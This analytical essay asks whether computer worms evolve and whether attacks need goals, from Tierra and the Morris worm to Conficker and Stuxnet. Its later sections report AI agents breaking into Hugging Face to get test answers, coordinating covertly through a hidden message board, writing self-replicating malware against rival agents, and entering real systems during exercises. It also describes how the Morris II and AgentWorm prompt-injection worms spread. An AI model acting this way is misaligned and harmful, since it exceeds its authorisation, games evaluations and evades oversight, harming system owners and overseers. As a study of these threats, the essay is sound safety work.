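Natural selection requires that individuals differ from one another (variation), pass their differences on to their offspring (heredity), and leave more or fewer offspring because of those differences (selection). In *Darwin Inside the Machines*, Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami (2011) apply these conditions to malware (malicious software).

Computer viruses have heredity, because each copy inherits the whole program. Selection also operates, at least between different viruses, and changes in computers have repeatedly altered which ones succeed. White and colleagues describe the decline of Brain, one of the first PC viruses, which infected only diskettes and spread when people started their computers from them. As PCs with hard disks became standard, people did this less often and Brain became rare.

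Kephart and colleagues trace a longer series of changes. Viruses that infected program files were common until about 1992, when many people adopted Windows 3.1. These viruses tended to crash Windows 3.1, so users got rid of them, sometimes without knowing that a virus was to blame. Viruses in the start-up area of a disk coexisted with Windows 3.1 and flourished. They declined when Windows 95 began warning users about most changes to that area, and macro viruses, which travel inside documents, took their place.

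*Malware "Ecology" Viewed as Ecological Succession* (Smith, 2014) compares this history with succession, the process in which one community of plants and animals replaces another as conditions change. One kind of malware can help another spread, as Code Red II did by leaving back doors that the later worm Nimda looked for. Succession explains which of the available kinds become common, but not where new kinds come from.

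New kinds of infection could arise without a programmer only if copies differed from their originals, and an ordinary worm's copies do not. Selection made Brain rarer, but it could not turn Brain into a virus that infected hard disks, because no copy of Brain had even a slight tendency to infect them.

### How accurate copying must be

Evolution needs some copying errors, but too many destroy the information that selection has preserved. The chemist Manfred Eigen calculated the limit in 1971. In a simple version of his argument, a molecule consists of L units, and copying gets each unit wrong with probability u. The chance of a perfect copy is (1 − u)^L, which is close to e^(−uL). Suppose the original reproduces σ times as fast as any of its mutants, and that mutants never change back. The original then persists only if σe^(−uL) is greater than one, or

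u < (ln σ)/L

This limit on u is the error threshold. If σ is about 2.7, its natural logarithm is about one, and the longest sequence that can persist has about 1/u units. *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes* gives the example of a 1% error rate, which allows about 100 nucleotides (the units of RNA and DNA). At that length 37% of copies are perfect, but at 1,000 nucleotides only about one in 23,000 is, so the original would have to reproduce about 23,000 times as fast as its mutants to survive.

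The threshold raises a problem for theories of how life began, known as Eigen's paradox. *Hypercycle* explains that accurate copying seems to require proteins, but the sequences that encode proteins are too long to survive inaccurate copying. Present-day organisms already have the proteins they need for accurate copying. *Viruses in astrobiology* gives error rates of one in a million to one in 10,000 nucleotides for RNA viruses, and at most one in a billion for bacteria. At the highest of these rates, an RNA virus with 10,000 nucleotides makes about one error per copy. Its population therefore contains many variants, some of which may survive a drug or an immune response that kills the rest.

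A worm is at the opposite extreme. It uses the computer's copying machinery, which is extremely accurate, so it doesn't have to encode any of its own. Disks and networks detect errors and usually correct them. If one wrong bit in a trillion still got through, about one in 330 million copies of Slammer, which had about 3,000 bits, would contain an error. Slammer infected about 75,000 machines, and very probably they all had the same program.

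Machine code, the instructions a processor carries out directly, is brittle, so more errors alone would not solve the problem. A single wrong bit can turn an instruction into a different one or send the program to the wrong place in memory. Iliopoulos and colleagues cite a finding that evolution works best when 10% to 40% of mutations are neutral, neither helpful nor harmful. A lineage can then accumulate changes until some combination proves useful. The researchers estimate that the machine code of ordinary PCs tolerates mutations in only a fraction of a percent of a program.

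A few viruses have nevertheless changed by accident and survived. Iliopoulos and colleagues mention a copy of the CIH virus that was damaged in an inessential part of its code. It still reproduced, but most antivirus scanners no longer recognised it. An error in Microsoft Word also produced thousands of macro virus variants. Word often skipped the damaged lines, so a variant could keep spreading as long as the one command that copied it remained intact.

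These accidents met all three conditions, since the variants passed on their changes and scanners removed some variants more readily than others. While defenders recognise viruses by appearance, a change in appearance is enough to affect how well a virus reproduces. Iliopoulos and colleagues argue that viruses must also differ in what they do, but their own example of CIH suggests otherwise. None of these accidents, however, gave a virus a new way to spread.

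### Tierra

The ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer with its own machine language, in which programs could evolve much further (Ray, 1991, *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*). He used a simulation because real machine code was too brittle to evolve, and because he worried that programs evolving on real computers might become worms or viruses that were hard to eradicate. Outside the simulation, Tierra's programs were only data and could not run.

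Ray designed Tierra's language to tolerate mutation. It had 32 instructions, a number similar in scale to the genetic code's 20 amino acids and 64 three-letter "words". To refer to a place in memory, a Tierra program gave a short pattern instead of the exact numerical address that ordinary machine code often uses. The computer then searched nearby for the matching pattern, much as two molecules bind when their shapes fit. As a result, many programs could still run after a mutation.

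Ray wrote one 80-instruction program that measured its own length, copied itself into free memory and set the copy running. He placed it in a memory with room for 60,000 instructions. Tierra flipped about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so 3% to 8% of copies contained a copying error, well below the error threshold. It also occasionally flipped random bits in memory. When memory was nearly full, Tierra deleted programs, starting mostly with the oldest and those that had caused the most errors. Ray set no target for the programs, and those that left more copies became more common.

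Parasites soon appeared. Changing a single bit could create one by turning the pattern that marked the start of the copying routine into the pattern that marked the end of the program. A program with this mutation calculated its length as 45 instructions instead of 80 and left the copying routine out of its offspring. The short offspring could not reproduce alone, but when one searched for the missing routine, it often found the matching pattern in a neighbour and ran the neighbour's code.

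Other programs then evolved resistance. Some with 79 instructions drove out the 45-instruction parasites, but then a 51-instruction parasite evolved that could reproduce among them. Later, "hyper-parasites" exploited the parasites. When a parasite used a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine did not return control, so the parasite's processor then made copies of the hyper-parasite.

Tierra shows that self-copying software can evolve new abilities that no one designed, without being given a goal. Ray had to create the conditions for this, which were frequent but not excessive errors and a language that tolerates them. Worms on ordinary computers have neither, and Ray described them as "capable of self-replication, but fortunately, not evolution". Spafford also concluded that viruses do not evolve, because programmers make the changes to them.

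### New appearances and new versions

Some computer viruses change their code every time they spread. A polymorphic virus encrypts most of itself differently in each copy, and a metamorphic virus rewrites its code into an equivalent form. Iliopoulos and colleagues call this "cryptic variation", because each copy looks different but does exactly what its ancestor did. If defenders learn to recognise that behaviour, they can catch all the copies. A polymorphic virus also usually gives each new copy a different disguise from its own. A copy with an unusually good disguise therefore does not pass it on, so selection cannot improve the disguise over generations.

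Programmers have given computer infections their new abilities. Kephart and colleagues found that virus writers often built new viruses from important parts of old ones. The researchers could reconstruct family trees from the shared code, as biologists do from shared genes, and a single 20-byte sequence could identify dozens of related viruses. Virus writers also responded to improved scanners by hiding their code. A corrected version of Code Red replaced a failed one within a week, though the revision made it spread faster rather than hide better.

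Ackley (2000) argues in *Real artificial life* that this kind of change is still evolution. In a large system that nobody controls, designers' intentions do not necessarily make the process any different, because the market or the environment still determines which designs survive. The three conditions support this argument up to a point. Code families vary, pass on their features and succeed or fail, and the conditions do not require the variation to arise by chance.

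If variation comes only from authors, the programs evolve together with the people who revise them. A worm already in circulation cannot become better at spreading, and a defence that stops one copy will stop the others until someone releases a new version. Unlike natural selection, authors can borrow code from an unrelated family, or make ten changes together when any one of them alone would have broken the program.

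Software can now do some of this revision. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an espionage group whose AI agents automatically rebuilt its malware when security products detected it, while human operators maintained the process. Such automation shortens the time between versions, but the malware need not copy itself or produce its own variants.

### What an AI worm could pass on

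An AI worm might be less brittle than a fixed one, because much of it consists of text and weights. A language model can usually follow an instruction that contains a spelling mistake, and small changes to its weights often make little difference to its output. Ray had to invent a language with this kind of tolerance, which language models already have. The harness is still ordinary code, however, so it remains brittle.

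Notes are the most likely source of inherited differences. A harness could let the model write notes about what happened on one machine and send them with the next copy. Copies that had run on different machines would then carry different notes. If some notes helped a worm spread, those notes would become more common. Unlike most genetic mutations, these changes would come from experience and might usually be useful.

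Inaccurate copying could still ruin the notes. Suppose each generation's model rewrites 100 items and has a 1% chance of losing or distorting each one. Only 37% of the new sets of notes will be error-free, as with Eigen's 100 nucleotides. A harness that copied the notes as a file would avoid this loss, but the notes would then vary only where the model added something.

A worm's instructions could vary between copies if the model could edit them. A copy that lost its instruction to spread would leave no descendants, but one that lost an instruction to spread slowly might leave more than its relatives. Over many generations, selection could favour faster spread even if the worm's maker wanted it to spread slowly and no copy had the goal of spreading.

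A worm's model weights are the part least likely to change during an outbreak. Computers copy them exactly, so they would change only if the worm retrained its model. Training normally takes much more memory and processing than running the same model, and few infected machines could train a large one.

A fast-spreading worm also soon runs out of machines to infect, which leaves it few generations in which to evolve. Iliopoulos and colleagues point out that bacteria in one long experiment took about 31,500 generations to evolve the ability to feed on a new substance, and that a computer virus could go through as many in a few weeks at most. At ten seconds per generation, that many would take less than four days. But Slammer had infected nearly all of its targets after about sixteen doublings. After that, a worm can reproduce only when someone cleans a machine without patching it or connects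 a new vulnerable one. A slower worm that persisted for months would give selection more time to act.

Nobody appears to have shown an AI worm evolving in any of these ways. Guan and colleagues' worm devised different attacks for different machines, but that alone doesn't show evolution, because one unchanged model can respond differently to different targets. To show evolution, researchers would have to run early and late copies from the same outbreak against the same machines. If the late copies spread better, the researchers would then have to trace the improvement to an inherited trait and show that copies with that trait had left more descendants.

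## Whether an attack needs a goal in order to spread

The parasites in Ray's simulation multiplied even though he gave them no target, and a Python program can print its own code without representing copying as a goal. Spreading across a real network is harder, because a worm must get into machines whose owners want to keep it out. Whether it needs a goal to do that depends partly on what "goal" means.

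### Four meanings of "goal"

People use the word in at least four ways:

- A represented end is a goal in the sense used so far, an outcome that the system represents and chooses its actions to reach. A chess program that searches for moves leading to checkmate has one.
- A maker's purpose is what the person who built or released a thing wanted from it. A corkscrew has a purpose in this sense, although nothing in it represents a bottle.
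- A selected function is an effect that helps to explain why a thing exists, because earlier copies with that effect left more copies. Pumping blood is the heart's function in this sense.
- A useful description is one that lets observers predict a thing by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires and acted sensibly on them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance. Someone playing against a chess program can often predict its moves by assuming that it wants to win, without knowing its code. For Dennett, a thing whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way has goals, and there is no deeper fact to discover.

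### The argument from rates

The argument that worms need no goal starts from the reproduction number, R, which must be above one for a worm to spread. R is calculated only from rates, such as how often each copy probes other machines and how quickly owners clean infected ones, so the calculation includes no goal of the worm or of anyone else. Real worms have had an R above one without representing any goal, so spreading does not require one.

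Even with R above one, chance may end an outbreak early. Suppose R is 1.5 and the number of new infections that each machine causes varies at random (following a Poisson distribution). The chance q that the infections descending from one machine die out then satisfies

q = e^(1.5(q − 1))

which gives q ≈ 0.42. A worm released on one machine would therefore fail about 42% of the time. Released on ten machines at once, it would fail only about once in 6,000 attempts. A maker who wants the worm to spread can improve its chances in this way, but a worm that nobody wanted would still succeed more often than not.

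Goals may still affect the rates of spread, even though the condition for spreading doesn't mention them. A maker's purpose influences how fast a worm probes and which vulnerability it exploits. A goal represented in the system itself could raise R if the system changed its methods when they failed. A function acquired through selection has no such effect of its own, because it is a record of what helped earlier copies spread. Nor does describing the system as having a goal, even if the description is useful, because the description concerns what observers can predict.

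The claim that real worms have spread without a goal is the hardest to assess, because the answer depends on what "goal" means. Slammer, which picked an address, sent a packet and repeated, clearly had no internal representation of an outcome to pursue. "Goal" can also mean a function that arose through selection, but a worm cannot need one for its first outbreak, because selection acts only on things that have already made copies.

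One can predict a simple worm's behaviour better from the rule it follows than from a goal of infecting machines. For example, the rule implies that copies will waste probes on machines that already have the worm, which a program trying to spread would avoid. One can still describe any worm as trying to infect machines. If that counts as having a goal, the goal follows from the worm's behaviour, and the attacker does not have to supply it.

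The remaining question is whether an attack needs a maker who wants it to spread. Ordinary worms are not enough to settle this, because nearly all of them had such a maker. Better evidence comes from programs that did something their makers had not intended or no longer wanted.

### Creeper and the Xerox worms

Bob Thomas, a programmer at Bolt Beranek and Newman, wrote the program Creeper in 1971. It would start printing a file on one computer, stop, move to another and continue there. Ray Tomlinson, who later wrote a version that sometimes copied itself, told OSNews that Creeper demonstrated a system for moving programs to less busy computers. It moved "because it could, not because it was advantageous to do so". The operators of the other machines had agreed to take part, and at most 28 computers could have received it.

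The original Creeper left each machine as it entered the next, so the number of running copies never grew. Once it occasionally copied itself instead of moving, each copy produced more than one successor on average. Tomlinson could not remember exactly why copying had seemed interesting, but he thought he had imagined programs that would split in two when they found more data to analyse elsewhere. He pointed out that a bug might make such a program forget which data it had already visited and copy itself forever. He wrote another program, Reaper, to find copies of Creeper and shut them down.

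*The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) described programs at Xerox PARC that ran in several "segments", each on a different computer in a laboratory that had more than 100. Each segment stored the number of machines the worm should occupy and a list of the other segments. If one stopped responding, the rest found an idle machine and had it load a copy. The simplest program, the "existential worm", did no other work, and Shoch and Hupp joked that "its sole purpose in life is to stay alive". They gave its segments a random self-destruct timer to test how well the worm replaced them.

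The stored number is arguably a represented goal, like a thermostat's set temperature, because the worm acted to close the gap between that number and its actual size. But the number limited the worm's spread. When worms grew too large, the cause was often wrong information. If someone disconnected the cable between a worm's two segments, each segment treated the other as lost and started a replacement on another machine. Reconnecting the cable left two worms on four machines, even though every segment had followed the rule for keeping the worm at two.

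One small worm, left running overnight, crashed 100 machines before Shoch and Hupp stopped it with a special packet they had prepared for such an emergency. When the researchers restarted a machine, the worm soon loaded itself and crashed it again. Shoch and Hupp guessed that a copy had become corrupted on its way between machines and could no longer start properly. If so, a random error caused the damage without creating a better replicator. The crashed copies could not copy themselves, so surviving segments elsewhere in the building must have kept sending them out.

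### The Morris worm

Morris's check for existing copies failed to keep the number of copies down. Seeley's *A Tour of the Worm* explains why, using a reconstruction of the worm's code. When a new copy found an older one on the same machine, the two drew random numbers to decide which would quit. Under Morris's one-in-seven rule, some copies skipped this draw and so could never lose it. A copy that lost still did a lot of work before it quit, and a new copy tried to infect another machine before it made the check at all. New copies also had no record of the machines their parents had infected, so they kept trying to infect them again.

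The check came closer than any other part of the program to representing a goal, and, like the number in the Xerox worms, it was meant to limit copying. The program flooded machines because the check was weak. According to the Second Circuit, Morris had a second safeguard in mind. Shutting a computer down killed the worm, and operators typically did this every week or two. That would have kept the number of copies low if reinfection had been as slow as he expected.

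The worm's behavior could look like determination to an observer. Seeley's timeline records that the worm reached the main computer science machine at the University of Utah at 8:49 p.m. Pacific time and had made it unusable by 10:06. An administrator killed all the copies at 10:20, but 21 minutes later new ones had overloaded the machine again. An observer who assumed that the worm "wanted" to hold the machine would have predicted this correctly, though reinfection required only other infected machines nearby. That observer would not have expected a program built to stay hidden to reveal itself by overloading its hosts.

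Morris's lawyers argued that the government had to prove he intended to cause the damage as well as to enter the computers. The Second Circuit held instead that the statute required intent only for the unauthorised access. He was therefore legally responsible for damage he may not have wanted, because he had deliberately started the process that caused it. Morris received three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

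### Conficker after its operators left

Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, kept running after its operators abandoned it. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, describe how it infected Windows computers through a vulnerability that Microsoft had just patched. Each day, infected machines tried 250 new internet addresses where the operators might have left instructions. A group of companies and researchers registered or blocked these addresses, which cut the operators off from most of the machines, and the operators eventually stopped sending instructions. Six years after the group's intervention, nearly a million machines were still infected and still trying to fetch instructions.

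The worm persisted partly because people were slow to clean infected computers. Asghari and colleagues found that infections seemed to disappear more slowly than people replaced computers running the old Windows XP system. But the worm also kept infecting new machines. Dark Reading described it as spreading on its own through unpatched computers. CyberScoop's *Conficker worm still spreading despite being nearly 10 years old* reports that the security company Trend Micro counted over 2.5 million successful infections in 2017.

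A worm in decline can therefore last a long time. When R is below one and few machines are infected, the number of infections falls at the rate g(1 − R), where g is the cleaning rate. Suppose machines stay infected for two years on average and R is 0.8. The number of infections then falls by about 10% a year, and a drop from five million to one million takes 16 years. If the worm stopped infecting new machines, the same drop would take about three years, so new infections can prolong an outbreak by years even if nobody intends them.

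### A worm made by a random error

The makers of all these programs intended some movement or copying, but a program could spread without any such intent. Suppose a program on each computer in a company sends a daily report to ten other computers, which run any program that arrives in a certain folder. A disk error changes one number in one copy, which then sends its own file to that folder instead of the report. The ten recipients run the altered program, and each sends it to ten more.

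Nobody wanted this worm, nothing in it represents a goal, and it has no ancestors that selection could have favoured. If an attacker had deliberately written the same program, bit for bit, it would have spread in the same way. The attacker's purpose would explain why the program existed but would not change what it did once released.

Such accidents must be very rare. Slammer was 3,008 bits long, so random bits would match it exactly with a probability of one in 2^3008, or about one in 10^905. Many other sequences would also work as worms, but nobody would expect to find one by chance. The imaginary error is more plausible only because programmers had already written the routine for sending files and the rule for running them. A program can spread without having been designed to, but a program that can spread is by far most likely to have been designed for it.

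### What goals contribute to an attack

Almost every worm started with someone's goal, so the number of outbreaks depends on how many people want to cause them. A critic of the argument from rates could say that this is what matters in practice. It is a good reason to deter attackers, but deterrence does not stop a worm that is already spreading. In 2011, police in several countries arrested people connected with a fraud that had used Conficker to sell fake antivirus software. The worm was still on nearly a million machines years later.

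Goals may matter more when defenders adapt. In December 2008, Conficker's authors updated it to spread through USB devices and shared folders with weak passwords as well. When defenders began to block the 250 addresses it generated each day, the authors used two lapses in the blocking to install a version that generated 50,000 a day and could also pass updates directly between infected machines. The worm could not have devised these changes itself. Without further updates, it had only the methods its authors had already given it, and the number of infections fell.

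However, the abandoned Conficker worm also faced weaker opposition. Asghari and colleagues suggest that some internet providers did not think the neutralised worm was enough of a threat to justify helping customers remove it. Conficker's long survival shows that an attack can persist without a goal when defenders have lost interest, but not that one could survive a determined effort to remove it.

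Knowing an attacker's goal can also help defenders predict what an attack will do next, though for a fixed worm the code is usually a better guide. Teams at Berkeley and MIT had completely disassembled the Morris worm less than two days after its release, and they could work out its behaviour without knowing what Morris wanted. But defenders could learn from Conficker's code only that it would fetch and run new instructions. Its operators chose those instructions, and the fake antivirus software, which sold for $50 to $100, made sense once one knew that they wanted money.

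Nobody can yet read a language model's weights the way those teams read Morris's program, so researchers have to measure what the model does in different situations.

### Propensity and capability

A system's capability is what it can do when someone directs it, and its propensity is how often it does something in given circumstances. Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, instructed the models in its replication study to copy themselves, so their success is evidence of capability, not of a tendency to copy themselves unasked.

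Both affect the reproduction number. Suppose a system has n opportunities to copy itself, tries on a share p of them, and succeeds in a share c of its attempts. Then

R = npc

If each copy has ten opportunities to spread, a 20% chance of trying each one and a 30% chance of success when it tries, it makes an average of 0.6 new copies (R = 0.6), and the copies die out. An instruction that makes the system try every time raises R to 3 without making the system more capable. Propensity, the rate at which the system tries, may be high because of a goal, an instruction or a habit acquired in training.

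Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested models' willingness to attack in a simulation based on a real incident. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to their tests. In Anthropic's simplified simulation, a model could complete its task only by doing something similar. Anthropic made the break-ins easy so that the result would depend on willingness rather than skill. Eight standard Claude models never attacked the simulated Hugging Face. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in its training tasks attacked it in 38% of runs.

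### Three agents with conflicting tasks

In another experiment, agents produced self-replicating programs that their task had not called for. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes how researchers gave three copies of the same Claude model access to one server and told each to rewrite the server's software in a different programming language. At first, none of the agents had information about the others. The researchers watched for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times with each model they tested.

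The agents consistently ended up in what Anthropic calls a "turf war". Each soon concluded that the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly found and stopped rival programs, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. Anthropic describes some of this code as "increasingly aggressive, self-replicating malware".

These agents come much closer than any fixed worm to representing a goal. Each had a written task and, in its reasoning before acting, judged steps by whether they would help complete it. But the task was routine programming, and self-replicating code was useful because a rival could easily remove a single program. So a system may start something that copies itself without having copying as its goal, just as Morris wrote a worm to make a point about security.

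Like Morris, the agents had written ordinary programs that had no representation of a goal and would have kept running even if their makers had changed course. In many of the runs that ended in a truce, the agents removed their malicious code and asked for a person to step in. If they had agreed to a truce without removing the code, the scripts would have kept running.

The outcome depended heavily on the model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though sometimes only after one agent had locked the others out. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers gave up the task their users had set. These agents therefore did not pursue even their assigned task unconditionally.

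Anthropic does not report how many copies the malware made or its reproduction number. The agents already had administrator powers on the server, so they did not need to find a way in. The experiment is good evidence that an ordinary task can lead a model to write self-replicating code, but it does not show how far such code would spread among machines defended against it.

### Models that entered real systems

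Anthropic's September 2026 assessment covers four incidents in which Claude models entered real computer systems during security exercises. Each model had to break into a practice target and find a secret piece of text. Each model was told it had no internet access, but the exercises were connected to the internet by mistake.

| Model | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package that 15 outside systems installed, then used a leaked password or key to enter a security company's database | The session ran out of time |
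| Internal research model | Lost contact with its target, attacked neighbouring machines and broke into an outside party's system | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target, and downloaded and altered user records | The company's server stopped responding |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Accidentally cut off its own target, then entered an outside party's system | The model used up its allowance of text |

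Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task. It attributed the incidents to recklessness in pursuing that task and biased reasoning about whether the systems were real. None of the models copied itself, so the incidents are not examples of spreading, but they are relevant to how much we can infer about a system's goals from its persistence.

The early Opus 4.6 tried to end the exercise when it could no longer reach its target, but the command failed because of a fault in the software around the model. It tried to give up seven more times during the run, but also broke into someone else's system. Anthropic later replayed part of the internal research model's run with a working command for ending the task without penalty. When the replay started from the point where that model found its target gone, the model quit within four steps every time. The models continued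 their original attacks partly because they had no way to stop, so those attacks alone do not show a strong drive to find the secret text.

The replays of Mythos 5 suggest that its persistence also depended on its recent actions. When Anthropic inserted a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time if it came three steps earlier. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect". A stable goal of staying within the rules should not weaken so much in three steps. The behaviour looks more like a habit that builds up during a run, though such a habit can do as much damage as a goal.

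It is harder to determine what the models believed. Anthropic replayed the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing its package, adding evidence that the internet was real. The model then wrote that the internet might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned the plan in every replay only when a message stated outright that the machine it was contacting was real. Perhaps the model did not believe its own statements that everything was simulated, or perhaps its beliefs had little influence on its actions. Anthropic reports that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. The same difficulty affects any claim that a model has a represented goal, because the model's account of its aims may not describe what guides its actions.

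A more direct test for replication would vary whether copying helps the agent with its task. An agent that copies itself only to complete its task should stop when copying no longer helps. If it continued even when copying made the task harder, that would suggest that copying had become a goal in itself or a habit. Neither the multi-agent experiment nor the four incidents included such a comparison.

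### Behaviour that spreads between agents

Anthropic found no coordination in its four incidents, since each run involved only one model. Anderson explains in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that OpenAI's agents did coordinate, using file names in an internal software store as a hidden message board. Some agents used attack methods that others had posted, and some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing so. This behaviour spread without any program having to copy itself. Anderson cautions that the agents who found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so the messages may have strengthened that tendency more than they created it.

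OpenAI once cleared the board without noticing what it was, and the agents eventually rebuilt it. Anderson argues that any process that removes such groups of agents will favour those with the most persistent goals, because those groups survive. If groups differ and pass on their differences, the argument gives reason to expect more persistent behaviour. But selection acts on what a group does, so a group that rebuilt its message board out of habit would survive as well as one that had a plan. In this case the agents were pursuing only the answers to their tests.

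## How much an attack must know about its targets

To break into a web server, a worm has to send input that the server will mishandle in a specific way, and working out that input takes information about the server. The worm's maker can use this information before release to write the exploit, and the running program can use information during the spread to choose between actions. Worms differ mainly in how they divide this work between the maker and the program. A worm can work with very little information of its own if its maker had a lot.

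### Competence without comprehension

Dennett used the phrase "competence without comprehension" for the ability to do a job well without understanding it. One of his examples is an automatic lift, which answers calls in a sensible order and never moves with its doors open. The engineers had reasons for these rules and may have recorded those reasons as comments in the source code, but the compiler discards the comments and the lift works just as well without them. Dennett thought natural selection had produced many such competences without an engineer. Termites, for instance, build elaborate mounds although no termite has a plan of one.

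The phrase fits a fixed worm while it is running. Slammer broke into tens of thousands of machines, and nothing in its program explained why its packet worked. But the packet worked on only one flaw in one company's software, and a person had understood that flaw. A fixed worm's competence is therefore very narrow, and more like the lift's than the termite's.

### Code Red

According to *Code-Red Worms*, an account by the internet traffic research group CAIDA, Riley Hassell discovered the flaw that Code Red exploited. The security company eEye published details of the flaw on 18 June 2001, and the worm appeared 24 days later. The worm's author could therefore build a working exploit from a published description, without having to find the flaw.

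The worm did not check what kind of device it was attacking as it spread. It sent the same request to every address on its list, and the request crashed or restarted some printers, routers and modems that the worm could not infect.

All copies of the worm's faulty first version worked through the same lists of addresses. In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and claffy report that they monitored a block of about 16.7 million addresses and saw the infected machines all probe the same 23. The researchers could also reconstruct the lists from the worm's code. The first three machines to send probes were not on any list, which suggested that the attackers had broken into them separately to start the outbreak.

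The corrected version differed only in how it started its random number generator, which gave it no new information about its targets. It still infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours. If that is roughly the number of machines that were vulnerable, only about one random address in 12,000 belonged to a vulnerable machine. But each copy sent about 11 probes a second, and a failed probe used almost no resources.

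### Fixed worms that check or choose

Code Red II, a separate worm that exploited the same flaw, used slightly more information as it ran. It checked whether a machine already had the worm, and it started twice as many simultaneous searches if the system language was Chinese. It also favoured nearby addresses. Half of its probes went to addresses that shared the first of the four numbers in the infected machine's address, and another three-eighths to addresses that shared the first two. CAIDA explains that machines on one network are more likely to run the same software. The worm's author supplied that generalisation, and the program needed only its own address and some arithmetic to apply it.

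A worm can also carry several methods and use whichever one works. The Morris worm brought compiled versions of itself for Sun and VAX computers. Spafford's analysis shows that it did not need to identify the machine first, because it could try one version and then the other. Its overlong line of text contained instructions only for the VAX, and on a Sun it merely crashed the program that received it. The worm could not add a third option, but with only two, trying both is as good as knowing which is right, provided that a wrong guess does no harm.

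### Stuxnet

Stuxnet carried far more information about its target than these worms did, but used it for damage rather than for spreading. Falliere, O Murchu and Chien (2011) concluded in *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* that Stuxnet was written for one industrial control system or a set of similar ones. It was meant to reprogram the small computers that operate the machinery and to hide the changes from the plant's staff. An early version would have closed valves in the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, according to *Stuxnet 0.5* by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues. The payload had a "fingerprinting" stage to identify the equipment it had reached.

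Stuxnet needed none of this to spread from one office computer to the next. It used Windows exploits, including zero-days, that worked whether or not the computer had anything to do with uranium. *Symatec Report Shows Stuxnet Worm Targeted 5 Iranian Facilites* (McCaney, 2011) reports that researchers traced 12,000 infections to five organisations in Iran, and that the worm spread far beyond them.

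The makers could accept this because a program can recognise a target without being given its location. They did not need to know the route to the plant if enough copies of Stuxnet spread and each could check its surroundings. The early version spread only through project files for Step 7, the software that engineers use to program such controllers, so it travelled mostly among people who worked with the right kind of equipment. McDonald and colleagues call it less aggressive than the later versions.

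Even Stuxnet's detailed description of its target was not necessarily a system model. Comparing a plant with that description only establishes whether the two match. Stuxnet's developers had already predicted that closing the valves would damage the centrifuges.

### Morris II

Because a prompt worm runs no code of its own, any understanding that its spread requires has to come from the AI system that reads it. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, built one called Morris II to attack e-mail assistants. (Stav Cohen is not the Fred Cohen who defined computer viruses.)

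Morris II spreads through e-mail assistants that store incoming mail. When a user writes a message, the assistant looks up stored e-mails on similar subjects and gives them to a language model as background. The worm is an e-mail containing text that the model treats as instructions. The model copies this text into the new message, along with private details from other e-mails, and the recipient's assistant stores the result. This spread is passive, since the worm stays in the mailbox until a lookup retrieves it. The researchers also built an active version that makes the assistant forward the message at once. They ran both on an assistant they had written themselves, using their own e-mails, so the experiments do not show how commercial products would have responded.

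For a revised version of the study, Cohen and colleagues took 100 e-mails from each of 20 employees of Enron, an energy company whose internal mail is public. They assumed the attacker did not know which model the assistant used, how its lookup worked or what the mailboxes contained. They placed the worm in each mailbox and had the assistant write 3,000 messages. When each lookup returned 20 e-mails, about one reply in five contained both private data and a complete copy of the worm. An average e-mail would appear in a fifth of such lookups, so the model must have followed the worm's instructions nearly every time it received them.

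A little information about the victims made the worm easier to find. The researchers tried several opening paragraphs and measured how often a lookup that returned 70% of the mailbox included the worm. The lookup included it 77.1% of the time with an opening about Enron, the victims' company, and 19.5% of the time with a general greeting. An average e-mail would turn up 70% of the time, so naming the company made the worm only slightly easier to find than ordinary mail, while the greeting made it much harder.

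The copies also had to stay intact. Cohen and colleagues passed the worm along chains of 20 mailboxes, giving it to the model at each step so that failed lookups would not affect the results. More than 90% of the attempts succeeded up to the eleventh step, but by the twentieth the rate was between 40% and 80%, depending on how many other e-mails the model received. Results also differed by model, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet copying the worm almost perfectly throughout and Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rate falling to 64%. The researchers counted only exact copies, so they may have missed altered ones that still worked.

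The abstract of a later version, *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), reports that each infected assistant infects 20 others within one to three days. If one message in five succeeds, that would take about 100 messages to different people, so the speed depends heavily on how much mail users send.

### AgentWorm

Morris II returned to the model only when a lookup retrieved it. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a more reliable attack on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program with more than 40,000 active installations. Each OpenClaw agent keeps its standing instructions in files that it can edit and that the harness loads at the start of every session. The worm is a message that persuades an agent to add the worm's text to these files. The agent then carries out the added instructions at every start and passes them to other agents in shared chat channels.

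The researchers ran 2,250 trials on an isolated network. They combined three delivery routes (a web page, an add-on package and a direct message) with three payloads and five language models, and ran each combination 50 times. A trial succeeded only if the agent stored the text, carried out the payload after a restart and then passed the worm on, which happened in 63% of trials. Add-on packages succeeded in 82% of trials, compared with 51% for web pages and 55% for direct messages.

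An infected agent could make up to three attempts on each target. The last column below gives the expected success rate if all three attempts were independent and each was as likely to succeed as the first.

| Model | First attempt | Up to three attempts | Three independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 62% | 84% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 78% | 90% |
| GLM-5 | 48% | 56% | 86% |
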